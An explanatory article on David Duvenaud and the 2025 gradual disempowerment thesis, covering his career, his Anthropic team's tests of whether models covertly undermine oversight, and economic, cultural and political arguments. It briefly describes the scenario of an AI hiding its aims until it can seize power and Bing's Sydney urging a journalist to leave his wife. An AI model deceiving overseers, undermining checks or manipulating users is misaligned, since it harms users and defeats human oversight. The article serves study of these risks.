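# David Duvenaud, the University of Toronto and the debate over gradual disempowerment

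## How David Duvenaud moved from testing AI models to structural risk

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over their economy, culture and governments as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in running society, even if no AI system seizes power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set it out in a paper in January 2025. Duvenaud teaches computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto, where he is an associate professor. He became known for his work on the mathematics of neural networks, then spent about sixteen months at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where he led a team that tested AI systems. Since leaving, he has worked mostly on gradual disempowerment, a risk that tests of a single system do not cover.

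### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. "Post-AGI" means the period after such AI exists. Alignment is the degree to which a system, whether software, a company or a government, does what people want. Much technical safety research aims at single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably serves the intentions of one person or group. An assistant that books the flight its user asked for and doesn't hide a mistake it made meets that standard, regardless of how the booking affects anyone else.

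Structural risk is danger that arises from incentives and competition among many actors, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious person. Duvenaud gave a small example in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded in the summer of 2025 and released the following January. People who watch clickbait often regret the time they spend on it, and its producers know that it is clickbait. But a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views to those who don't. Even if every producer had a perfectly aligned AI, the market would still reward clickbait. Each AI would do its job, but neither the producers nor the viewers would much like the result.

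### From neural networks to Anthropic

Duvenaud's résumé, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud* (last updated on 8 June 2026), lists his first company as a 2006 machine learning consultancy that built forecasting systems for energy utilities. He studied for his doctorate at Cambridge until 2014, spent two years at Harvard, and joined the University of Toronto in July 2016. In September 2017 he co-founded the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, where he is still on the faculty.

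The next year he wrote his best-known technical work, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, with Ricky Chen, Yulia Rubanova and Jesse Bettencourt. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. A deep neural network transforms its input in a series of steps, or layers. In one common design, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, so that h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t)), where h is the network's internal state and f is a learned function. Duvenaud and his co-authors let the steps shrink towards zero, which turns the sum into a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h(t), t). A standard numerical solver can then compute the output, taking more steps where the problem is hard and fewer where it is easy. The approach suits data that arrive at irregular times, such as medical measurements, because the state has a value at every moment and not only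 at fixed layers.

This work had little to do with society, but safety was already a side interest. Duvenaud spoke at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, in 2014 and 2015, and he helped organise a NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI in 2017. In February 2022 he told the researcher Vael Gates that he was a "hanger-on to the AI safety world" (*Interview with David Duvenaud*, 2022). He also said that somebody trying their hardest to build AGI would not work on his niche. He had chosen it partly because it was fun and did not need a large lab's engineering effort.

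The view of risk he gave Gates was close to the one he published three years later. He shared the usual worry among AI safety researchers that machines might make themselves more powerful in a runaway event, but he was "also just worried about our normal institutions", and wondered why people in the field did not talk more about runaway governments and social movements. He saw North Korea as evidence that a miserable political order could last for decades without AI, and he expected AI to make control easier. He also predicted that most people would become economically marginal, because employers had a strong incentive to replace unreliable humans. The good thing about present civilisation, he said, was that "it really does need people to run it", and people were right to fear that they would lose their power once they stopped being useful. He compared this to what happened to monkeys after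 primates produced a species slightly smarter than themselves and slightly out of line with their interests, since no monkey can now change human minds by giving a speech.

So Duvenaud was worried before he joined Anthropic, and what changed later was mainly what he did about it. In between, he moved towards problems of oversight. In 2023 he, Dami Choi and Yonadav Shavit published a protocol that would let a developer prove to an outsider what data a model was trained on. On his university home page, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, he presents it as an answer to what a "nuclear inspector" for large neural networks could check.

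Duvenaud joined Anthropic in June 2023, on sabbatical from Toronto, and stayed until October 2024. He led Alignment Evaluations, a team of five that tested whether a capable model could covertly undermine the people and procedures that keep it in check. A developer that relies on those checks needs evidence that they would hold even if the model were misaligned. Such evidence fed into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments for managing the risks of more capable models.

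Competition between companies complicated even this work. In an online discussion of the tests, Duvenaud said he thought a crisis at a lab would involve the lab concluding that it could deploy a model safely only with expensive precautions or a great deal of oversight, while knowing that its competitors were about to deploy something similar anyway. Researchers call the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from making an AI aligned an alignment tax. Duvenaud argued that good tests can lower this tax by helping a lab find the least burdensome precautions that work. The lab would still have to decide what to do if those precautions were more burdensome than the ones its rivals were taking.

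### Why he changed subject

Duvenaud traces the change to a question he asked people at several labs. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled asking them, if their lab succeeded in building an aligned AGI, "how does it end up that it's running the country or the world". He thought a government would demand a version that never refused its orders, and that the lab would have to comply one way or another. The AI would then be aligned, but to the government. The kind of alignment research his own team did doesn't solve this problem, because it takes the choice of whom the AI serves as given.

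In the online debate that followed the 2025 paper, a critic sketched how people might keep their influence through personal AI representatives. Duvenaud replied that he was happy to have finally found someone with something substantial to say. He said that over the previous two years he had asked many people at the major labs, including founders, for any details of a good post-AGI future, and almost none had thought about it nearly as much as this critic. He had not heard of any plan that went beyond "we'll solve alignment while avoiding an arms race". The closest thing he had found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher and one of his co-authors at Anthropic, which barely covered power, the state or the role of people after AGI.

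Duvenaud is recounting private conversations, and he does not say how many people he asked or which companies they worked for. Founders may also have had plans they did not share. Still, for most of those two years he was a team lead inside a leading lab and was looking for a plan, so if one existed, it was not widely known among the people who would have had to carry it out. His impression had not changed by the summer of 2025. After the first workshop on life after AGI that he co-organised, he told the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there" (*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*).

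Another reason is that Duvenaud thinks the slower kind of harm is beyond a single company's scope to fix. He told 80,000 Hours that lab staff are mostly sympathetic when he raises the subject, and that many call it a huge problem, but safety policies such as Anthropic's deal with sudden catastrophes. He gave the example of AI girlfriends and boyfriends, asking what a lab is supposed to do if everyone starts to have one. He does think companies can monitor what is happening and publish what they find.

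A university suited the new subject better. Duvenaud said tenure exists so that somebody like him can work on a "crazy direction that most people disagree with", perhaps without particular expertise in it. He called himself an amateur in the social sciences and said he hoped his "insultingly naive" attempt would provoke historians, economists and sociologists into doing the job properly. That caveat also applies to the 2025 paper, since its claims are largely about political economy and his training is in machine learning. He thinks most economists still assume that machines will keep complementing human labour, and so never model the case that worries him. Among computer scientists he sees a selection effect, in which colleagues who expect AGI soon have left for the labs and those who remain tend to be dismissive.

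Duvenaud is still involved in testing AI models. In October 2025 he spoke on tests for dangerous capabilities in the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025), and he advises several AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He told 80,000 Hours that research on preventing a sudden loss of control is still "massively underinvested in". He thinks the question of how to align a whole civilisation gets even less investment, though it is also much harder to make progress on. He acknowledged that in one sense the cause is not neglected at all, since almost everyone favours better institutions. But few people ask how to redesign institutions with the help of language models, and for a world in which those institutions no longer need human labour.

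Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some of their influence gradually and then lose the rest quickly, through a coup or a failure of alignment. He put the probability of doom at 70% to 80%, by which he meant that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, even if people are still alive. He said his estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he could regard a world of flourishing competitors to humanity as a good outcome. The estimate also depends on his expectation that competition will beat coordination in the long run, and he told listeners not to take his answer to that question very seriously.

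### What he works on now

Duvenaud made the argument to a general audience in The Guardian on 4 May 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary of the essay, he warned that while labs race to prevent a rogue AI takeover, people are quietly being outcompeted in every part of society. He expected people to hear of friends who had lost their jobs and could not easily find new ones, while companies froze hiring because they expected better AI workers the following year. The remaining work would increasingly consist of accepting an AI assistant's suggestions. He proposed tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise and speak up for themselves, and learning how to steer civilisation as a whole.

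Duvenaud now works mainly on civilizational alignment, which his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, defines as understanding "what it will take to keep states and institutions aligned to human interests" after AGI. He has called the misalignment of civilisation "possibly a second alignment problem". In his example, a government deploys an AGI slightly smarter than people for its own internal use. Some officials want its written principles to put world peace first, others want domestic interests first, and the system ends up with a muddle of both. It never manages to arrange cooperation with other countries. Meanwhile, factions inside the government compete to edit the principles, until the AGI serves the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. The AGI follows its instructions throughout, so nobody loses control of it in the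 ordinary sense.

This is why he cares so much about AI constitutions, the written principles that companies train their models to follow. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects politicians to fight over them, at first by adding lines that favour their own supporters. He wants people to treat changes to them as seriously as changes to a national constitution. He also has some sympathy for AI that people run for themselves. From June 2025 to March 2026 he advised Workshop Labs, a start-up that developed privately hosted models for individual users. Someone whose digital copy takes over their job would at least own the copy and collect its wages. He conceded that the company might also speed up the replacement of workers, which it hoped to soften, and that in the long run each person's data would become worthless.

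His most technical project is about forecasting. He and Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, set out to train language models only on text written up to a chosen date, such as 1930. The researchers can then check how much probability such a model assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940, and adjust their prompts until its forecasts improve. They would use the same method with a model trained on data up to 2025 to make forecasts for 2035. Duvenaud prefers headlines to fixed questions because nobody knows which statistics will matter. The employment rate, for instance, may turn out to be the wrong thing to ask about.

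One difficulty is that later knowledge leaks into the training text through wrongly dated documents, so the team uses language models to look for anachronisms, such as the phrase "genetic engineering" in a text supposedly from the 1930s. Questions can also reveal information about the future. Duvenaud said that if a visitor from the future asked him whether Lithuania was about to invade Canada, the question alone would make him start to worry. Having the model predict headlines avoids this problem, because it has to spread its probability over everything a newspaper might print, but its score can then depend on whether it guessed a president's new nickname. Duvenaud also expects events to speed up, so a method that works on the last century may do worse on the next decade.

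In 2026 Duvenaud, Radford and a third researcher released the first result, a 13-billion-parameter model from 1930 called talkie. He eventually hopes to have a forecaster that people on different sides of a dispute would trust to predict what happens if they fail to cooperate, so that a politician could justify an agreement that requires sacrifices before the harm was obvious. He told 80,000 Hours that his greatest fear about the project was that he would spend his time on the fun technical problems instead of the ones that matter.

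## The argument that people could lose control without an AI takeover

In most accounts of AI catastrophe, a system that seemed safe hides its aims until it is strong enough to take power. Kulveit and his co-authors described a scenario with no such betrayal in their 2025 paper. AI improves step by step, and companies, voters and officials hand tasks to machines, mostly for good reasons. If people permanently lost their influence this way, the researchers would consider it an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

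Others had described slow catastrophes before. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined machine learning getting steadily better at optimizing whatever people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, while people lose the ability to get what they care about, such as safety. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified large-scale AI risks by who would be responsible for them, and included harms that arise from the combined effects of many developers' products, for which no single person or company is to blame. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" existential risks, which strike abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until it cannot survive a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh's account with the 2025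 paper because both assume uninterrupted AI progress. The argument has little force if AI stalls well short of replacing most human work.

Kulveit and his co-authors added an explanation of why institutions have served people tolerably well so far. They think this is largely because institutions cannot run without people, and they ask what happens to the economy, culture and the state when that stops being true. A peer-reviewed version with the same thesis and a blunter title, "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), followed in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments. Its acceptance means that reviewers thought the argument deserved the field's attention, not necessarily that they agreed with the forecast.

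### The six claims

The argument has five premises and a conclusion, which differ a good deal in the kind of support they have. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem written for people choosing careers, restates them in plain terms.

| | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests today. | Data. Population, wealth and lifespans have grown, despite wars and pollution. |
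| Premise 2 | Two things keep them doing so: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' need for human labour and thought. | Data on how much the systems need people now, and history for the effects of that need. |
| Premise 3 | As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. | History, by analogy with states that live off oil. Full replacement has no precedent. |
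| Premise 4 | Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. | Present-day examples such as clickbait. How far it would go is conjecture. |
| Premise 5 | Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies shape the law. | History for the spreading. That it would outweigh efforts at repair is conjecture. |
| Conclusion | People gradually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently and perhaps to the point of extinction. | Conjecture. |

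The five premises don't rule out that people will notice the drift and stop it, so the argument also depends on competition. In the plain-language summary of *Position*, Kulveit and his co-authors predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut people out will eventually be replaced by those who don't.

80,000 Hours describes how this could look to the people involved. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Their rivals see them gain power and copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was better. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. The harm becomes clear only at the end, when people realize that the systems have been optimizing measures of success that don't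 quite match what is good for people.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is deliberate action to steer an institution, such as voting its leaders out or buying from a competitor. Implicit alignment is an institution's tendency to serve human interests because it needs people, whether or not anyone is trying to steer it. A ruler who cares only about military strength still has a reason to build schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people make better soldiers and build better weapons. A ministry needs clerks to carry out an illegal order, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist.

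People's explicit control depends partly on their work being needed. They buy things mostly with their wages, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "life can only get so bad when you're needed". If their work were no longer needed, people's explicit control could become much weaker even if they kept all their legal rights.

History supports this only in part. Slave economies depended completely on enslaved people, but their lives were terrible. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants more tightly to the land. Being needed seems to help people when they can also refuse to work or go to work elsewhere.

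Pensioners are a problem for the argument because they do little paid work, yet in rich democracies they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. A defender can answer that pensioners live among working people who love them and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive if almost everyone did as little paid work as pensioners do. Every known society has depended on human work, so history offers only cases in which implicit alignment partly disappeared.

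Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may be much richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of relative disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society run by benevolent AI systems. It also allows that humanity might one day choose to hand the future to AI systems it considers worthy successors. The worry is a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse. People in that position would also have no way to stop things from getting worse.

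### The economy

Coffee is a simple example of how the economy serves people. People want coffee and will pay for it, so farmers grow it, shippers carry it and cafés open early enough to sell it before work. These suppliers don't have to care about coffee drinkers, because the money is enough of a reason to serve them. But most drinkers earn that money by working.

In the second quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*, consumer spending made up 67.7% of United States gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a given period. Kulveit and his co-authors put labour's share, the part of GDP paid to people for work, at about 60%. These figures are the best data behind the argument. They show that the American economy sells mostly to people, and that people get most of their income by working in it.

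The paper also describes labour's share as remarkably stable, which is harder to defend now. On a narrower US government measure, which covers businesses outside farming, the share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell to another record low of 52.8% the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, the share for the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year before, a drop of slightly under one percentage point.

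AI probably explains little of the decline in labor's share of US income. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, after decades in which the share mostly stayed between 60% and 65%, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. Still, the decline shows that workers' share of income can fall for a quarter of a century without recovering.

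Consumer spending can also shrink as a share of the economy for other reasons. It fell from 71.9% of US GDP in 1939 to under 54% in 1942, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, as the government turned the economy over to war. But the government still needed people as workers and soldiers, and consumer spending later recovered. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about output being diverted from people who are not needed in any other role.

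"Gradual Disempowerment" names four pressures that would push companies to replace people. The most obvious is competition, because a firm that keeps a human in every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and eventually its decisions will also be worse. AI labour is also far easier to scale up. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can run another copy of a model for the price of the computing power. The third pressure is a gap in governance. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages and provide safe conditions for human workers, but they have no comparable obligations for software. Finally, expecting AI to replace people can weaken the human workforce before the technology is ready. A company that expects AI to do a job in five years has less reason to train someone for it, and students have less reason to study for it, so human workers become less capable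 while AI improves.

Comparative advantage is a standard reason economists doubt that people would run out of work. Even if machines are better at everything, they are not better by the same margin at everything, so it can be more efficient to leave people the tasks where the gap is smallest. But it doesn't guarantee that those tasks would pay enough to cover the cost of food. Duvenaud also objects that involving people in fast, machine-run production would come to seem "scary" or "irresponsible", according to the summary of his interview with Wiblin. If checking a person's work costs more than the work is worth, a company is better off not hiring anyone to do it.

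Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a mathematical model to work out what could happen to wages. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a frontier that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Doing more of one task cannot easily make up for too little of another. As long as labour is scarce, people work only on the tasks machines cannot do, and their pay is high.

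Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machines and other capital, and L the amount of labour. Labour stops being scarce once

Φ ≥ K / (K + L).

Beyond that point, there are more people than the remaining tasks require, so some have to do the same tasks as machines, and wages fall to what a machine would earn. The threshold is always below 100%, so wages can collapse while some tasks still require people. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with K = 4.6 and L = 1, which puts the threshold at 82% of tasks. Doubling the capital stock would raise the threshold to 90%. Wages therefore depend on whether automation advances fast enough to reach the threshold as investment raises it.

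They simulated four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise along with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
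| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start growing again from around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages fall by almost two-thirds, from the roughly 1.40 in the model's units that the starting values imply to 0.5. Output grows by 18% a year in the long run, so labour's share of income approaches zero. But if machines take over tasks at a moderate pace and some tasks always remain for people, those tasks become the bottleneck, and labour's share can approach 100%. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, even after machines could do them.

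The model supports one step of the thesis, that AI could make human labour cheap before it can do everything. It does not show who would suffer, because its single representative household owns all the capital and grows rich as its wages collapse. On the baseline numbers, that household eventually saves 56% of output and consumes 44%, a far smaller share than in the United States today. Yet it still makes all its own decisions, so a fall in consumer spending as a share of GDP would not be enough to show that people had lost control of the economy.

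A more recent set of projections from Anthropic, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, looks milder. The most extreme scenario has GDP 32% higher by 2030. In every scenario, pay for cognitive work grows more slowly than it would without AI, while other pay grows faster. Because wages also rise a little at first in the baseline AGI simulation, these projections don't contradict it, and healthy wage growth over the next few years would be weak evidence of whether a collapse is coming.

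Under relative disempowerment in the economy, people would live comfortably on dividends, pensions or state benefits while AI-run firms traded mostly with each other. Duvenaud told Wiblin that this period could last a long time and seem fine, with better services and cheaper goods. Absolute disempowerment would come later, when the machine economy had doubled so many times that some basic resource ran short. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, which the rest of society comes to see as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings. Korinek and Suh find a related effect when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model. In that version, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

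One objection is that people would own the machines and could keep the profits. Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed most of the new wealth. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the aristocrats mostly didn't own the factories, whereas today's shareholders own AI companies. His other example, absolute monarchs who ended up as figureheads, fits better. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep at least a small share of the income forever, but he claims that owners who neither produce anything nor understand what they own would be very vulnerable. This claim is the most speculative part of the economic argument, and the step from relative to absolute disempowerment depends on it.

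### Culture

The cultural argument draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which treats ideas, habits and stories as variants that people copy from one another with changes. Some variants die out, while others spread because people readily adopt them and pass them on, whether or not they are true or good for anyone.

Until recently a cultural variant needed human minds to survive, and this limited how much harm it could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required all their members to be celibate, so they could grow only by recruiting. They dwindled from several thousand people to a handful. A culture that ruined its members' ability to work or feed themselves would lose ground to its neighbours for similar reasons. This limit is loose. Smoking spread around the world even though it kills people, because it usually does so decades after they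 have passed the habit on. Cultures have also sustained wars and persecutions for generations. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that no culture could survive without living, functioning people.

Culture no longer needs people to spread it if AI can write, recommend and respond to cultural material. A variant could spread from model to model and keep spreading even if it harmed people or didn't interest them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that criticizes other parts of the paper, calls this a great point. In the notes' economic terms, cultural evolution previously had to stay within the range that kept people productive and therefore alive.

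The "Sydney" persona is an early example of a cultural variant that AI models can carry. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. People posted transcripts and commentary all over the internet, and developers trained later models on text that included them. Some of those models can now imitate Sydney on request, including models that Microsoft had nothing to do with, although nobody set out to preserve the persona. But people did most of the copying, because they found the story funny or alarming, so the case doesn't show that variants can yet thrive without human interest.

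Media offers the most concrete example of the premise that AI will pursue existing rewards more effectively than people do. Media companies already earn money by holding attention, but human writers and editors can learn only so much about what holds each person's. An AI system can make something new for every viewer and learn from every reaction. 80,000 Hours describes companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive content, which changes what people want and later becomes a means of political persuasion. AI companions could have similar effects. Someone whose closest confidant is an AI picks up tastes and opinions from it, and the company that runs it may care mainly about how long they keep talking.

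Relative disempowerment in culture might be pleasant. People would have more films, music and conversation to their taste than ever, but machines would produce most of it, and most new ideas about how to live would come from exchanges that didn't involve people. With absolute disempowerment, the prevailing culture would work against people's survival. It might persuade them not to have children, for example, or convince them that keeping humans alive was a selfish use of resources. Duvenaud told Wiblin that competition by default selects for "locust-like" beings that pursue growth for its own sake, and that nothing guarantees a place for things people happen to value.

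This part of the argument has the least data behind it. Culture used to depend on human minds almost by definition, and the history of destructive movements shows roughly how much harm it could do even then. Nobody has measured how much ideas already pass between AI systems without human involvement, or whether the ideas that do tend to be worse for people.

### States

Rulers need money, soldiers and officials, and for most of history they had to get all three from their own populations. This dependence is a check on their power. People who pay taxes can demand something in return, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order or leak it, so even a dictator has to worry about whether people will obey. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the security forces assembled there let them pass. But the check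 is far from reliable. Four months earlier, the Chinese army had shot demonstrators in Beijing.

Duvenaud also credits this dependence with producing democracy. He told Wiblin that liberal democracy spread around the time of the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and stronger armies, not because of moral enlightenment. The timing fits, but the Soviet Union educated its people and built a huge army and industry without giving them a meaningful vote. History therefore gives more support to the claim that competing states look after people's skills and health than to the claim that they have to give people a say in government.

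AI could replace all three things that rulers need from people. A government could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, use autonomous weapons and automated surveillance instead of soldiers and police, and run its offices with software instead of officials who might leak information. Kulveit and his co-authors predict in the summary of *Position* that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to make sure citizens are represented. This could happen without a dictator, since an elected government could take each step to save money or keep up with a rival country.

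Duvenaud expects mass unemployment to make matters worse by leading governments to restrict protest. Most people now have jobs and responsibilities and can't spend every day blocking roads. He told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, a state that still allowed today's forms of protest would collapse. Mass unemployment would also remove one reason not to restrict protest, since an economy that runs on human work requires people to move around and do business without asking for permission.

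Duvenaud thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would change politics. When people create their own wealth, one person's success doesn't usually hurt another. But if everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, more for one group means less for the rest, so each group has a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserves less support. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because people could also work together to make the pot larger.

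The nearest thing to a historical test is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its money from oil or another natural resource. Such a government doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and many oil-rich countries are autocracies. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They tracked countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian, which suggests that oil-rich autocracies may have had other things in common from the start. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

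The comparison is imperfect and may understate or overstate the danger. Rentier states still need soldiers, officials and oil workers, so their rulers depend on people much more than an AI-funded government might. They also trade with countries that run on human labour, and their citizens can emigrate to those countries. These differences probably mean that the comparison understates the danger. But several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and few political rights, which is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. If AI profits worked like oil money, people might lose their political influence but keep their standard of living. Norway's experience also suggests that having strong institutions in place before the money arrives matters a great deal.

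In a state with relative disempowerment, elections would continue and public services might be excellent. But voters would choose between politicians who rely on AI advisers for nearly everything and cannot change course against their advice. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, then fail every time because competition leaves them no workable way to do it. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would no longer protect people's property or safety when doing so got in the way of other goals, and people could not force it to. People also rely mainly on the state to protect their incomes and culture from the same pressures, so losing control of it would make losses in those areas much harder to reverse.

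## Why the authors expect checks and balances to fail, and what they propose

One objection to the argument is that the economy, culture and the state correct one another. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's filthy and dangerous meatpacking plants. It disgusted readers, meat sales fell, and by the end of June Congress had passed laws on meat inspection and food purity. Likewise, if AI let companies do without workers, voters could have the government tax those companies. If the government stopped listening, people could organise against it.

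Kulveit and his co-authors reply that the influence these systems have on one another does not inherently favour people. A company's money can pay for lobbying against food inspection as easily as for it. The correction of 1906 worked because people were involved at every step, reading the novel, buying less meat and voting for the congressmen. If AI produced most of the wealth, wrote most of the news and advised most officials, money, news and advice would still shape the law, but mostly to serve whatever the AI was optimizing for.

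The damage can also compound, because AI that frees a state from relying on its citizens' taxes could give it unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise and demand representation.

Even a successful correction in one system makes people depend more on another. Someone with a wage, a vote and a lively local press can lose one and fall back on the others. If the state replaces the lost wage, the person relies on their vote to protect their income as well as their rights, so any loss of political influence harms them more than before.

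The same incentives act on every system, so there may not always be a healthy one to compensate for the others. If AI processes claims more cheaply than an insurer's clerks, it can also replace the clerks at the ministry that regulates insurers, and a ministry that keeps its clerks may be too slow to regulate automated firms. Duvenaud credits competition with spreading democracy, but thinks it could have the opposite effect once people are no longer needed. He gave 80,000 Hours an example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe of how competition can override rulers' wishes. Prussia's elites resisted educating the population in the eighteenth century, but gave in because armies with muskets needed capable soldiers.

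This is the weakest part of the answer, because competitive pressure varies between institutions. An insurer can go bankrupt within a year, but a court has no competitor and can keep human judges for as long as the law requires them. Wiblin told Duvenaud he was unsure whether rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make leaders take away their citizens' political freedom, especially while those citizens still had wealth and a strong interest in defending their rights. Duvenaud replied that coordination between leaders could prevent a race to the bottom if it came early enough.

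### A basic income paid from AI profits

A universal basic income shows how burden shifting would work. If AI took over most paid work, wages would collapse, and so would the revenue from taxing them. The government would tax the profits of AI companies instead and send everyone a regular payment. People could still buy food and pay rent, so in economic terms the correction would have worked.

But it makes citizens depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer needs their work for its revenue.

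AI profits may be able to fund a basic income. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) models an economy in which machines can take over a continuous range of tasks, and estimates how productive AI must be before its profits can pay for a basic income without additional taxes. Under current economic conditions, the model implies that AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund payments worth 11% of GDP. This holds even in the worst case, in which no new jobs or tasks appear.

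In an economy the size of the United States in 2025, with 340 million people and a GDP of about $30 trillion, 11% of GDP comes to a little under $10,000 per person per year. Labour's share of GDP is several times larger. The payments would be worth more in a bigger economy, but people would have to rely on politics to keep the minimum and to get anything beyond it.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the payment because the state had a large deficit, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Politicians there have fought over the size of the dividend almost every year since. They have not dared to abolish it, but its recipients can vote, work and move to another state. A basic income after AGI would have to survive similar fights when people had no wages to fall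 back on.

Duvenaud expects competition between groups for public money to dominate people's lives. He told 80,000 Hours that many citizens, with no other way to get ahead, would become "full-time activists". The competition would continue even if the amount of public money grew exponentially, since people would no longer do anything to make it grow. A government that left people free to campaign would keep changing course to suit whichever group was winning that week, and he thinks it would eventually find a way to stop listening to its citizens.

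The state would also have to decide who counts as a recipient. Children would bring no economic return and would cost everyone else money, so Duvenaud and Wiblin both expect a lasting scheme to need limits on reproduction. Otherwise families might have to have as many children as possible just to keep their share. Digital copies of people, or hybrids of humans and AI, could also claim a share, and whoever defined what counts as a person would then control how much was left for everyone else.

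The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the wider danger seriously but doubts that paying taxes matters so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls Mitt Romney's remark, as a presidential candidate in 2012, about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote, and Romney lost. But many of them worked and paid other taxes, and others were retired workers, so the example doesn't show how a state would treat citizens it had never needed. Mowshowitz isn't reassured anyway, because he thinks ordinary people have little effective influence even now.

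The LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution*, an essay from a network of scholars of law and political economy, raises a similar worry, although it doubts that AI will ever automate labour on a large scale. It objects that a basic income would have the state absorb the social costs of automation while ownership of technology, production and data stayed concentrated. It also argues that technology executives who promote basic income are presenting their own decisions about work as inevitable.

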